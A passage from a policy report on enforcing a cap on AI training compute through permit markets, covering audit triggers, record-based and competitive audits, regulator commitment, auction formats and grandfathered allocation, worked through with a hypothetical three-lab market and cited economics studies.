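| 2 | 1% | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.1% | 23% | 10% | 37% |

Suppose nine in ten labs report honestly and the rest report half the compute they use. With a trigger of 1.5, the share of triggered audits that fall on honest labs is about half when the spread is 0.3 and about four in five when it is 0.7. The trigger should therefore start an audit but not count as evidence for a fine.

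A lab that reports half its use is also an easy case. In the three-lab market with weak enforcement, each lab hides 10 units. At a spread of 0.3, A, which uses 80 and reports 70, has an 18% chance of being audited. C, which uses 40 and reports 30, has a 35% chance, although both exceed the cap by the same amount. The trigger uses ratios, so when labs hide equal amounts, the largest is the least likely to be audited. An absolute trigger, such as a gap of 15 units, would have the opposite fault. Measurement errors grow with size, so honest large labs would often set it off.

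#### What a lab learns from a known trigger

If measurement were perfect and the regulator announced a trigger of 1.5, the three labs could use 225 units on 150 permits without setting off an audit. Measurement error removes this safe zone, because the measured use of a lab that goes up to the limit will often be above it. Better measurement can therefore make enforcement worse if the trigger stays where it is. When the spread of the error falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of an audit for a lab that uses 1.25 times what it reports falls from 27% to 3%. To benefit from the better data, the regulator has to lower the trigger to about 1.14. False alarms then return to 9%, and the regulator audits this lab 81% of the time.

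Very small violations are harder still. A lab that hides one unit looks almost the same as an honest lab, so its chance of being audited is almost equal to the false alarm rate. Even if every audit proved the violation, the probability of detecting the first hidden unit would be about 0.09. Full compliance in the three-lab market requires a probability of 0.3 when the fine starts at $100 million. If the trigger never led to an audit of an honest lab, it would do nothing to deter a lab from hiding its first unit.

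The usual response is to add random audits below the trigger. If the regulator also audits a fraction r of the labs that don't set off the trigger, an honest lab's chance of an audit becomes 0.09 + 0.91 × r, which reaches 0.3 when r is about 23%. The trigger then deters large violations, and the random audits deter small ones. With a spread of 0.7, an honest lab has a 28% chance of an audit from the trigger alone, so r has to be only about 3%, but this is because the trigger now selects labs almost at random.

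The regulator could keep the trigger secret, but with so few labs, their audit histories would probably reveal it within a few years. Theory doesn't favour secrecy anyway. Di Gregorio and Paradisi note that the rule that collects the most tax generally includes a published threshold, provided the authority can commit to its audit rule in advance and taxpayers care only about the average outcome. Sanchez and Sobel (1993), in *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies*, found that under these conditions the tax agency's best policy sorts reported incomes into at most three groups, so a finely graded schedule of audit rates would gain it nothing. Both results are about raising revenue. A regulator with a firm cap needs random audits as well because, unlike a tax agency, it can't write off what it loses above the threshold.

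None of this helps if a lab logs training as serving, because no gap then appears. Random audits could still find the violation.

### Audits that depend on a lab's record

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, offered an explanation for the Harrington paradox, which is high compliance despite little enforcement. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes his model. The regulator sorts firms into a good group, which it rarely audits, and a bad group, which it audits often. If it catches a firm in the good group cheating, it moves that firm to the bad group. The firm can return only after passing an audit.

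Suppose the fine is twice what a lab gains by cheating for a year, and audits always reveal the truth. The regulator audits 5% of the good group and 60% of the bad group each year.

1. In the good group the expected fine is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 of the gain, so labs cheat. The regulator catches 5% of them each year and moves them to the bad group.
2. In the bad group the expected fine is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the gain, so labs comply. The regulator lets one in twelve of the labs that pass an audit return, which is 5% of the group.
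3. The two flows balance when the groups are the same size. Half the labs then comply, at an average audit rate of 32.5%.

If the regulator instead audited every lab at 32.5%, the expected fine would be 0.65 of the gain and nobody would comply.

However, the comparison makes the scheme look better than it is. With the same number of audits, the regulator could permanently select 65% of the labs and audit half of them each year, without using their records. The expected fine would equal the gain, which is just enough to make all the selected labs comply. The improvement in this example therefore comes from concentrating the audits.

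Records add something of their own when labs in the bad group comply even though the expected fine there is *below* the gain, because they want to get out. Economists call this leverage. If the gain from cheating is 1, Friesen's condition for compliance in the bad group becomes, with Harrington's rules for moving between groups,

1 ≤ f₂ + β × m₂ × (f₂ − f₁) / (1 − β × (1 − m₁))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the expected fines in the good and bad groups, m₁ is the chance that a cheating lab leaves the good group, m₂ is the chance that a complying lab leaves the bad group, and β is the value a lab places today on a dollar next year. With β = 0.9 and both chances still at 5%, an audit rate of 40% in the bad group is enough. The expected fine is then 0.8, but the prospect of leaving the bad group adds about 0.22. The average audit rate falls to 22.5%. Permanently choosing half the labs and auditing them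 at 50% would require an average rate of 25%, so using the records saves a tenth of the audits.

Friesen's own version needs fewer audits. The regulator moves labs into the bad group at random, never audits the good group, and releases a lab as soon as an audit finds it complying. With the same fine and β, half the labs comply when the regulator audits about 29% of the bad group and moves 29% of the good group into the bad group each year, so the average audit rate across all labs is below 15%.

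#### Why this is a poor fit for a cap

Friesen shows that sorting firms into groups gives no advantage if the goal is full compliance. The threat of being moved to the bad group deters a lab only because the lab would have to stop cheating there. A lab that always complies loses nothing by the move, so the expected fine in the good group has to deter cheating on its own, as it would without groups. For some fines and costs, Friesen's version can't reach high compliance. Having half the labs comply may be acceptable to a regulator of thousands of small polluters, but in the three-lab market it means that all three labs cheat at once in about one year out of eight.

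The scheme is also slow. At 5% a year, a cheating lab stays in the good group for an average of 20 years. If every lab starts there, only about a fifth have moved to the bad group after five years. It would be much better to start every lab in the bad group and let labs earn their way out. About four-fifths would still be in the bad group after five years.

Other objections concern what the regulator knows. Raymond (1999) shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them. This is less of a problem in a permit market, because every lab saves the same permit price on each unit it hides. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2006) find that a pollution regulator with a limited budget should concentrate on the firms that value pollution least. Without trading, that might mean auditing C first, but the uniform permit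 price gives the regulator less need to target labs this way.

A record also shows only what audits have proved. Heyes (1998) cites a 1979 study by the US General Accounting Office, which found that only 3% of the plants the Environmental Protection Agency had listed as complying with its air pollution rules actually were. Because compute audits often fail to prove anything, the good group would contain both honest labs and labs that hide violations well.

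The opposite danger is that an audit finds a violation where there is none. Cason and Gangadharan describe a variant with a third group, for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. In theory, this variant greatly reduces violations. But if audits sometimes make this error, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to audit every firm in every period. A record-based scheme for compute should therefore let old findings expire.

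#### The scheme in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students, who each made 61 choices between complying and violating. The good group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, and the bad group a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In the case that tested leverage, complying cost 200, more than the bad group's expected fine of 150, but a student who passed an inspection there had a 90% chance of returning to the good group. In theory, everyone in the good group should violate and nobody in the bad group should. The actual violation rates were 89% in the good group and 37% in the bad group.

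The theory predicts that violations in the bad group jump from 0 to 100% when the chance of returning drops from 90% to 10%. Among the students, they rose only from 37% to 49%. Even when complying cost only 7 and was clearly the better choice, about one in six violated. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people choose the more profitable option more often but not always, and they reject risk aversion as the main cause. If labs behave similarly, a regulator that audits just enough to make honesty the more profitable choice should expect a fair amount of cheating.

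Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Cason and Gangadharan cite one study in which American pulp and paper mills were inspected more often for one or two quarters after a violation, as they would be under the scheme. Another study, of Canadian petroleum storage sites, found that inspections only slightly deterred later violations.

### Comparing labs with one another

The regulator could audit whichever lab looks least compliant, instead of using a fixed trigger. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops and tests rules of this kind, which compare firms by what they disclose or by imperfect signals of their compliance. Each firm then has a reason to look more honest than its rivals. *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) combines this with Harrington's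 idea by having firms compete to stay off the list for future audits.

Experiments on competitive audits are fairly encouraging. In *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021) report an experiment with 131 participants in which competitive audits always led to more truthful reports than random audits. A later version of the work, co-authored by Oestreich and Soldà, adds that competitive audits can make use of what participants know about each other's emissions, while random audits can't. This would suit AI, where rival labs watch each other closely. But competition doesn't guarantee honesty, since a majority of participants misreported in most periods when Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2015) compared an audit tournament with random audits. Letting participants see one another's behaviour had no significant effect.

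One advantage of ranking over a fixed trigger is that it cancels errors common to all labs. If the regulator overestimates every lab's utilisation by 20%, the false alarm rate rises from 9% to 23% with a trigger of 1.5 and a spread of 0.3, but the order of the labs stays the same.

With three labs, though, the ranking is unreliable. Suppose the regulator audits the lab with the largest ratio of measured to reported compute. If A alone reports half its use, the regulator picks A 91% of the time at a spread of 0.3 and 63% at a spread of 0.7. If all three report half, the underreporting doesn't affect the ranking, so each lab's chance of an audit is one in three, the same as if all were honest. Three companies could arrive at this strategy without ever discussing it. If all three are honest, the regulator still audits one of them, and a lab whose compute it consistently overestimates because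 of unusual chips could have the largest ratio every year.

Ranking labs is safer when it sets the order of a waiting list for extra audits, beyond a minimum audit rate that applies to every lab regardless of how its rivals behave.

### Whether the regulator will carry out its threats

All of these rules assume that the regulator will carry out the audits it announced. Once the reports come in, it has a reason not to, because if the rule works, labs have been honest and an expensive audit will find nothing. Engineering & Science notes that under the cutoff rule, the audits bring in no extra revenue, but without them the incentive to be honest disappears.

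Suppose an audit costs $15 million (an invented figure) and always reveals the truth, and the fine for hiding 10 units is $1.5 billion, as in the three-lab market. A regulator that considers only the money will audit a lab only if it thinks the chance of cheating is at least 1%. If it believes all labs are honest, it won't audit, and once labs expect this, they cheat. Unless the regulator makes a binding promise to audit, labs end up cheating about 1% of the time, just often enough to make audits worthwhile. If the regulator expects to collect only one fine in six, they cheat about 6% of the time.

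The regulator may also lack the money for audits. In Sanchez and Sobel's model, the government gives its tax agency a smaller budget than the agency would like. A government reluctant to fine its leading lab would have another reason to keep the regulator's budget small.

The law could remove the choice by requiring an audit whenever a lab sets off the trigger, holding the lottery in public and paying for both from a fee on permits. With so few labs, the fee would be modest. Auditing all three every year would cost $45 million, or 1% of the value of 150 permits at $30 million each. For income tax, by contrast, auditing everyone is impractical. People who can examine a training cluster properly are probably scarcer than money. It would therefore be sensible to give every lab above the coverage threshold a routine audit each year, and use the gap trigger, the lottery and each lab's record to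 decide which labs the best auditors should examine in much more depth.

Auditors judged or paid by how many violations they find would skip the labs that a credible threat of audit has already made honest, and the threat would lose its force. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2013) studies the case where firms are unsure how good an agency's auditors are. A weak agency can get some compliance by copying the behaviour of a strong one, and the share of audits that find a violation may be no guide to the quality of the agency's work. The regulator could test auditors better by having a cooperating lab hide a known amount of compute, without telling the auditors, and checking whether they find it.

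## Selling permits at auction

In the simplest theory of permit markets, labs that have to buy permits at auction train no less and cheat no more than they would if grandfathering gave them the permits free. But the theory assumes conditions that a market of three labs probably would not meet.

### When allocation changes only who pays

The theory comes from pollution control. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*, showed that a competitive permit market leads to the same pattern of emissions no matter how the government first hands out the permits. The same result holds for compute with imperfect audits only if labs take the permit price as given, trade at no cost, can borrow what they need, and face audits that don't depend on how many permits they first received.

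In the profit formula used for setting fines, a lab's n₀ starting permits only add p × n₀, a fixed sum that the lab can't change by using more compute or buying more permits. Its best choices are therefore the same for any n₀, including the zero permits it holds before an auction.

In the three-lab market with a detection probability of 0.1, the price is 20 and the labs hide 30 units in total. The table shows what each lab pays for permits under three allocations, in millions of dollars. A minus sign means the lab earns money by selling permits.

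| What the regulator does with the 150 permits | A pays | B pays | C pays | Public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions them all | 1,400 | 1,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Gives each lab 50 | 400 | 0 | −400 | 0 |
| Gives them all to C | 1,400 | 1,000 | −2,400 | 0 |

In every row the labs end up holding 70, 50 and 30 permits, and each hides 10 units.

The last row isn't realistic, because C would be the only seller and would be unlikely to take the price as given. An allocation rule changes prices, compute use or cheating only when one of the four conditions fails, as one does here. Trading costs also have an effect, because they keep compute use slightly closer to the initial allocation. Suppose all labs are honest, each receives 50 free permits, and each permit traded costs $2 million in fees. Lab A then buys 19 permits instead of 20, so it uses 69 units and C uses 31.

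### A test in Los Angeles

In 1994, regulators in the Los Angeles area started a market in permits for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. It covered 392 facilities, and each received free permits on a schedule fixed years ahead. Facilities with more permits emitted more, but this is weak evidence that the extra permits caused the extra emissions, because the regulators had given more permits to facilities where they expected cuts to be expensive.

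Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, got around the problem by using random differences in allocations. To prevent a rush of trading at one deadline, the regulators had randomly assigned each facility to one of two yearly cycles. One group's allocation dropped every January and the other's every July, so for half of each year, otherwise similar facilities had allocations that differed by about 13%.

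In a plain comparison, facilities with 10% more permits emitted 4 to 5% more. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the random differences in permits, they found no statistically significant effect. In one of their estimates, 10% more permits led to 0.8% lower emissions, but the 95% range runs from about 8% lower to 6% higher, so it doesn't rule out the 4 to 5% increase. A second version of the estimate does rule it out. Fowlie and Perloff (2013), the published paper of the same title, also supports the view that a facility's emissions don't depend on how many permits it receives. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes the result as support for the theory but not proof, which seems right.

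The test also measures only how facilities respond to having more permits for half a year. It can't show whether a generous allocation over many years changes what they build, or whether an unequal allocation gives someone market power. The main analysis leaves out the 27 electricity generators because they could move the permit price, although adding them back didn't change the result. A lab as large as A is more like those generators than like the typical facility. Trading costs seem minor, since participants in the Los Angeles market put brokers' fees at 1 to 3% of a trade's value, which would be less than $1 million on a $30 million permit.

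### Three ways to run the sale

*Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions* (Cramton and Kerr, 2002) compares the main auction formats. In a sealed-bid auction, each lab privately tells the regulator how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator adds up the bids and finds the clearing price, at which demand equals the number of permits for sale. Winners pay the clearing price for every permit in a *single-price* auction, and the amount they bid for each permit in a *pay-as-bid* auction.

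In an *ascending-clock* auction, the regulator announces a price, the labs say how many permits they want, and the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. A lab may not increase its quantity as the price goes up, so it can't sit out the early rounds and then bid once its rivals have shown their hands. With honest labs that bid their true demand, the clock in the three-lab market runs like this:

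| Price ($m) | A asks for | B asks for | C asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 210 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 |

With a detection probability of only 0.1, the clock would stop at 20, so an auction doesn't reveal the full-compliance price either.

A pay-as-bid auction would raise less than the full $8,650 million that the compute is worth to the three labs. A lab that bid its full value for every unit would gain nothing, so each one tries to guess the clearing price and bid slightly above it. Small bidders tend to be worse at guessing, which is one reason Cramton and Kerr prefer a single price. Their first choice is a clock auction, because bidders can learn from one another's demand before they commit themselves, and their second is a sealed single-price auction.

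Their recommendation is for carbon, where they considered market power a negligible problem because they counted more than 1,700 likely buyers, the largest needing 5.6% of the permits. In the three-lab market, Lab A needs 47%. Newer theory may not help either. *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism* (Bonesini and Lanaro, 2026) lets the regulator adjust the supply of permits continuously through an auction, but still assumes that no company is big enough to influence the price.

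### Bidding the price down

Suppose the labs comply fully, B and C bid truthfully in a single-price auction, and nobody can resell permits afterward. Lab A knows its rivals' demand and works out its best bid:

1. At a price of p, B and C together buy 140 − 2p permits. This leaves 10 + 2p for A.
2. If A buys q permits, the price is therefore (q − 10)/2. Each extra permit raises the price of *all* A's permits by half a million dollars.
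3. A's profit is 100q − q²/2 − q × (q − 10)/2, which simplifies to 105q − q². It is highest at q = 52.5.

So A asks for 52.5 permits instead of 70, and the price falls from 30 to 21.25. Economists call this demand reduction. Auction revenue drops from 4,500 to 3,187.5, and A's profit rises by about 306. B's profit rises more, by 476, because B pays the lower price without giving up any compute.

The permits are also misallocated. One more unit would be worth 47.5 to A, while B and C are using units worth only 21.25 to them. The total value of the compute falls 2.7%, from 8,650 to about 8,420. A regulator that cares mainly about the cap may not mind this much, since total compute is still 150 units. But the public loses $1.3 billion, and the low price could again mislead the regulator about how tight the cap is.

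#### Underbidding and cheating

With weak enforcement, underbidding also changes who cheats. A lab with few permits hides compute until one more unit is worth no more than the expected fine on it. For A, holding n permits at a detection probability of 0.1, this means

100 − (n + v) = 10 + v, or v = (90 − n)/2

When A takes the price as given, it holds 70 permits and hides 10 units. When it bids strategically, it again buys only 52.5 permits, at a price of about 15.6, and hides almost 19 units. B and C buy more permits than before and hide fewer than 6 units each. The three labs still hide 30 units in total, a result specific to the example's straight-line demand and fines, but A now accounts for most of them. The rule that labs facing equal fines and detection hide equal amounts therefore no longer holds when one lab can move the price, and the dominant buyer is the lab to audit first.

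#### Letting others resell

If permits can be resold after the auction, a trader could buy them at 21.25 and sell them to A, which values its next permit at more than twice that price. Traders who expect to resell at 30 will bid the auction price up toward 30, so A's underbidding will achieve little. Cramton and Kerr would open both the auction and later trading to everyone.

European experience suggests that traders would take part in the auctions. Crépey, Drapeau and Tadese (2025), in *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes*, report that financial firms bought about 80% of the permits auctioned in the EU carbon market in 2023. Such firms make it easier for small companies to enter the market, but they may have market power of their own. In Crépey and colleagues' model, when companies can buy only through these middlemen, the middlemen push the auction price down and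 keep part of the difference, leaving both the regulator and the companies as a group poorer than under an equivalent tax. The model compares two extremes, everyone buying directly and everyone buying through a middleman. The paper suggests, without direct evidence, that middlemen may have contributed to a recent fall in revenue from permit markets. Labs that can bid for themselves would be less exposed to the middlemen's market power.

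#### What experiments show

People underbid when they can move the price. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) reviews several experiments. One found substantial underbidding in single-price auctions, whether bids were sealed or open. Another found it in internet auctions with two bidders and two units. In auctions of sports cards with more bidders, underbidding shrank as competition grew but didn't disappear. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) likewise found that adding bidders or units significantly reduces underbidding. A compute auction would have plenty of units but can't easily have more bidders, and the evidence is most discouraging for auctions with only two or three bidders.

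It is hard to say whether pay-as-bid would do better. Ausubel and colleagues prove that in general either format can do better, both on revenue and on getting units to those who value them most. Pay-as-bid often does better when bidders are alike, but A, B and C aren't. Laboratory experiments have slightly favoured the single price on revenue, except where bidders' values fall steeply with each extra unit. A study of Turkish government bond auctions found that pay-as-bid had raised more than a single price would have, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the two formats raise the same revenue on average. According to Kasberger and Woodward (2025), equilibrium bids in auctions of many units are usually too complex to compute. A designer will probably have to test the formats on simulated or human bidders.

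### Paying large bidders to be truthful

Vickrey pricing removes the incentive to underbid. Each winner pays the value that other bidders lose because it took part, so its own bid doesn't affect the price it pays per unit. Davis, Totschnig and Vetta (2026), in *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets*, explain how the economist Lawrence Ausubel turned this rule into a clock auction, in which the price rises and a bidder "clinches" a unit at the current price as soon as the other bidders' total demand falls below the number of units on sale.

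In the three-lab market, B and C together want only 140 permits at a price of zero, so A clinches 10 permits for free. Each $1 million rise in the price lowers B and C's combined demand by two permits, so A clinches two more. The clock stops at $30 million, as before.

| Lab | Starts to clinch at ($m) | Permits | Total payment ($m) | Average price ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 900 | 12.9 |
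| B | 5 | 50 | 875 | 17.5 |
| C | 15 | 30 | 675 | 22.5 |

The permits go to the labs that value them most, and each lab does best by bidding truthfully. But the regulator collects 2,450, less than the 3,187.5 it gets from a single-price auction in which A underbids. This revenue ranking depends on how B and C behave, since Ausubel and colleagues find that Vickrey pricing raises more than a single price when bidders are alike and all of them underbid. The largest lab also pays the least per permit, and the smallest pays the most. A rule that charges a newcomer 75% more per permit than the market leader would be hard to defend. Cramton and Kerr would also accept some inefficiency so that everyone pays the same price.

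### Buying permits to keep them from rivals

A dominant lab can also bid too much. B and C can't train with permits that A holds, so A will buy more than it needs if it gains enough from weakening a rival.

Suppose A buys 90 permits in the single-price auction instead of 70. The price rises to $40 million per permit, B gets 40 permits and C gets 20. Leaving aside any benefit from weaker competition, A's profit falls from $2.45 billion to $1.35 billion. To shut C out completely, A has to push the price to $60 million and buy 130 permits for $7.8 billion, although it would use only 100 of them. Shutting C out for one year costs A $5.25 billion compared with bidding truthfully.

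Cramton and Kerr thought that trying to corner the carbon market would be foolish because no firm could keep so many competitors from buying permits. In a market with two competitors, the plan is expensive but feasible, and A might think it worth paying $5.25 billion if a year's lead lets it keep C's customers permanently. In a related case, Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence that some electricity generators used their purchases of nitrogen oxide permits to raise Californian power prices in 2000 and 2001. The Los Angeles regulators removed the generators from the permit market in January 2001.

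Hoarding doesn't push total use above the cap. In the example where A shuts out C, total use falls to 120 units because 30 permits go unused. But A now has 100 units of compute, enough to train a much larger model than it could with 70. If the regulator worries about the single most powerful model, hoarding makes the problem worse even though total use falls.

#### Purchase limits

The usual remedy is to limit how many permits one bidder may buy. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the carbon market of several north-eastern US states, holds quarterly sealed-bid auctions in which all winners pay the same price per permit, and it limits each bidder to 25% of the permits on sale. A 25% limit would not work for three labs, because together they could buy at most 112.5 of the 150 permits.

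A limit of 75 permits, half the cap, would not reduce total value in the three-lab market if everyone complied. Lab A wants only 70, and it could raise the price no higher than 32.5 by overbidding. A limit of 60 lowers the price to 25 and reduces total value by 75, because A gives up compute that is worth more to it than to its rivals. With weak enforcement, A also has a stronger reason to cheat, and by the formula above it hides 15 units instead of 10.

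The regulator therefore wants a limit just above what the largest lab actually needs, but it doesn't know that amount and A will exaggerate its need. The limit also has to cover whole corporate groups and permits bought after the auction, or A will buy through a subsidiary or from a trader. A limit doesn't prevent underbidding, because A's best bid of 52.5 is within either limit.

### Few bidders and little cash

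Three labs could together keep the price low without meeting. Suppose each has a good idea of how many permits it would win in a clock auction if everyone bid truthfully, and asks for only that many at the opening price of zero. A asks for 70, B for 50 and C for 30. Demand equals supply, so the auction ends at once and raises no money for the public.

None of them can gain by asking for more. If A asks for 80, the price starts to rise, but B and C keep asking for 50 and 30 permits until the price passes 30. A ends up with the same 70 permits at a higher price. The permits go where they are worth most and the cap still holds, so only the price would look suspicious. *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2016) notes that single-price auctions generally have several equilibria of this kind, in which bidders bid less than their true value for every unit after their first.

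A clock auction makes it easier for labs to hold back demand together, because each can watch the others do it. Cramton and Kerr point out that bidders can't signal to each other if the regulator announces only total demand, but with three labs, each can subtract its own bid to work out its two rivals' combined demand. Davis and colleagues cite an experimental analysis in which ascending auctions could be more efficient than sealed single-price ones but were possibly more vulnerable to collusion. Sealed bids with a reserve price, below which the regulator won't sell, look safer for such a small market.

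Lack of cash is a particular problem for entrants. Suppose C can raise only $600 million. At a price of 30, it needs $900 million for its 30 permits. In a truthful single-price auction, C now gets about 23 permits, the price falls to 26.4, and A and B share the rest. The loss in total value is small, at about 39, but C loses nearly a quarter of its compute for reasons unrelated to how well it would use it. A richer rival could reduce C's share further by bidding up the price.

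Smaller quarterly auctions, as Cramton and Kerr suggest, would let C spread its payments. This suits a scheme in which labs surrender permits only at the end of the year. The regulator could also accept payment in instalments, but it would then have to deal with labs that fail before they finish paying.

### The case for auctions and the industry's reply

Cramton and Kerr argue that giving permits away doesn't protect customers. Energy prices rise because carbon is scarce, and free permits only determine who keeps the money. Their example is American mobile phone licences. The government gave the first ones away in the 1980s, and calls remained expensive. Prices fell after it auctioned more licences, because the buyers competed with the existing companies.

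Their main argument is that auction revenue could replace other taxes. They estimate that carbon auctions would raise about $125 billion a year at $100 per tonne. They also cite an estimate that each extra dollar of ordinary tax costs society $1.30, because taxes discourage work and investment. Replacing those taxes with auction revenue could therefore raise national income by as much as $40 billion a year. They also expect auctions to encourage innovation and to avoid years of lobbying over who deserves free permits.

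According to Cramton and Kerr, the energy industry replies that companies need the money from free permits to invest in cleaner technology and that the government would waste the revenue. Cramton and Kerr answer that the evidence linking cash to innovation is ambiguous, and that many innovators would be new firms, which get no free permits. They concede that the government might spend the money badly, but expect such a large sum to attract scrutiny. They also cite estimates that 4.3% of the revenue would cover the losses of coal shareholders and 15% would cover the losses of oil and gas shareholders.

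Some of these arguments apply to compute better than others. The three-lab auction raises $4.5 billion, so by the same rule of thumb the tax benefit is only about $1.4 billion. The innovation argument assumes that better technology lowers the permit price, which hurts firms that own free permits and helps firms that must buy them. A better training algorithm may instead make each unit of compute more valuable and raise the price. The argument about newcomers is probably stronger for AI than for energy. Cramton and Kerr suggest that phone companies accepted auctions partly because many powerful firms in that fast-growing industry were newcomers who didn't expect free licences.

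### Spending the money on audits

Auction revenue could also pay for better enforcement, which would in turn raise more revenue. In the three-lab market, raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.3 ends the cheating and lifts the price from 20 to 30, so the auction raises $4,500 million a year instead of $3,000 million. The regulator loses $450 million in expected fines, which leaves the public $1,050 million a year better off before paying for the extra enforcement. If auction revenue funds enforcement, the allocation rule also affects cheating, because auditing then depends on how the regulator hands out permits.

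This works only if a lack of money is what limits detection. At the proof rate assumed earlier, auditing every lab every year would raise the probability of detection only to 0.2. Raising it further would require better evidence, which may take years to develop even with more money. The law also has to let the regulator keep some of the revenue, whereas Cramton and Kerr want it to fund tax cuts. There is a small precedent in Los Angeles, where a fee on each trade (about $100 in 2006) helped pay for running the market.

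Tying the audit budget to auction revenue would be dangerous. If labs began to cheat more, or learned to hold the price down, the regulator would have less money for audits just when it needed more. A regulator funded this way would also be reluctant to tighten the cap below 120 permits, because with honest labs revenue peaks there at 4,800 and falls to 3,600 with a cap of 60. It would be better for the law to fix the audit budget in advance, pay it from the first money each auction brings in, and cover any shortfall from general taxes.

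## Giving permits away by past use, and mixing this with an auction

In a truthful auction, the three labs pay $4.5 billion a year. They keep that money if the regulator gives the permits away, as governments have usually done. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) lists markets in carbon, sulphur dioxide, fish and groundwater that began by granting rights according to past use. In the simplest theory, the choice affects only who pays, which *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* calls the independence property. But a lab that knows how the regulator will divide the permits can act to get more of them, and a lab as large as A trades differently depending on how many it already has.

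### How many permits each lab gets

| Rule | Free permits for a lab | How the lab can get more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | S × H_i / H | Use or report more compute before the baseline period ends |
| Updating | u × last year's reported use | Report more compute every year |
| Benchmarking | Output × benchmark × assistance factor | Raise its measured output |
| Entrant reserve | μ × planned use, until the reserve runs out | Qualify as an entrant and plan a bigger run |

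S is the number of permits the regulator gives away, H_i is lab i's use in the baseline period, and H is the total baseline use for all labs. The regulator chooses u and μ, the number of free permits per unit of compute.

With no cap, labs A, B and C would use 100, 80 and 60 units of compute, the points at which another unit is worth nothing to them. If the regulator uses these amounts as the baseline and gives away all 150 permits in proportion, A gets 62.5, B gets 50 and C gets 37.5. With a fixed baseline, nothing a lab does later changes its allocation. Updating moves the baseline forward each year, so a growing lab gets more permits and a shrinking one gets fewer.

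Benchmarking needs a measure of output, and AI training doesn't have a good one. A steelworks produces tonnes of steel, so a regulator can reward it for making each tonne with less carbon. Bornstein and Bedi report that existing carbon benchmarks are set at 90% of average efficiency or at the level of the best tenth of producers. They use FLOP as the output for AI, which makes some sense in their scheme because their permits cover electricity. If permits covered FLOP instead, the same rule would be equivalent to updating, because it would give each lab free permits in proportion to the compute it uses.

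*Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2003) finds that, in industries that can't affect the permit price, free permits based on output protect production and jobs at a distinctly lower cost than free permits based on emissions. This is because permits based on emissions also make it cheaper to pollute. A compute regulator would need a measure of output other than compute, such as revenue or the number of users served, and labs could inflate either.

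### The case for free permits and the case against

The main argument for free permits is that companies will accept them. Hahn (1981), in *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits*, points out that industry usually prefers ordinary pollution standards to taxes because standards come without a tax bill, and that free permits avoid the bill too. Some firms might favour a permit market because they would receive valuable permits. Their acceptance may matter a lot to a regulator who needs three powerful companies to cooperate with audits.

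Bornstein and Bedi argue that labs would move abroad if they had to pay for permits, which they call "AI leakage". They offer no evidence that labs would do so, and free permits based on a fixed baseline wouldn't stop them. If A keeps its 62.5 permits whatever it does, it can move its training abroad and still sell permits at home. B and C, which have 87.5 free permits between them, would buy 26 more at $13.25 million each, earning A about $345 million a year. Free permits keep a lab in the country only if it loses them by leaving, or if they depend on its current use. Such conditions have side effects. Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005) describe in *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency* how some European countries gave free carbon permits only to power plants that kept running for a minimum time, which encouraged old plants to stay open.

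Cramton and Kerr counter that customers pay higher prices anyway, and this is best documented for electricity. Neuhoff and colleagues cite an American model in which giving generators 20.5% of the permits free would cover the losses that higher electricity prices did not. In their own simulation of British power companies, emissions were the same whether permits were free or auctioned. The extra revenue roughly made up for the cost of buying every permit at auction, so free permits would have been a windfall.

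It is less clear whether AI labs would get a windfall. In the three-lab market, compute is worth $10 billion a year to the labs without a cap and $8.65 billion with one, so even if they got every permit free, they would be $1.35 billion a year worse off. But this assumes that a cap doesn't change the value of each unit of compute. If a cap makes good models scarcer and customers pay more for them, the labs could gain from it, as the generators did.

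Free permits also favour established labs over newcomers, and the public loses the auction revenue. Governments can also loosen the cap by giving away too many permits, as they did in the first years of Europe's carbon market. Each government divided permits among its own companies, with little verified data on past emissions. Permits traded at more than €20 a tonne by June 2005, according to Neuhoff and colleagues. In the spring of 2006, the first verified figures showed that emissions were a few percent below the number of permits issued. The price fell by more than half within weeks, and by the end of 2007 a permit was worth almost nothing.

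A compute regulator can avoid part of this problem by fixing the cap before dividing it among labs. Any extra permits a lab wins by lobbying then come out of its rivals' shares, which gives those rivals a reason to object.

### The race for a bigger baseline

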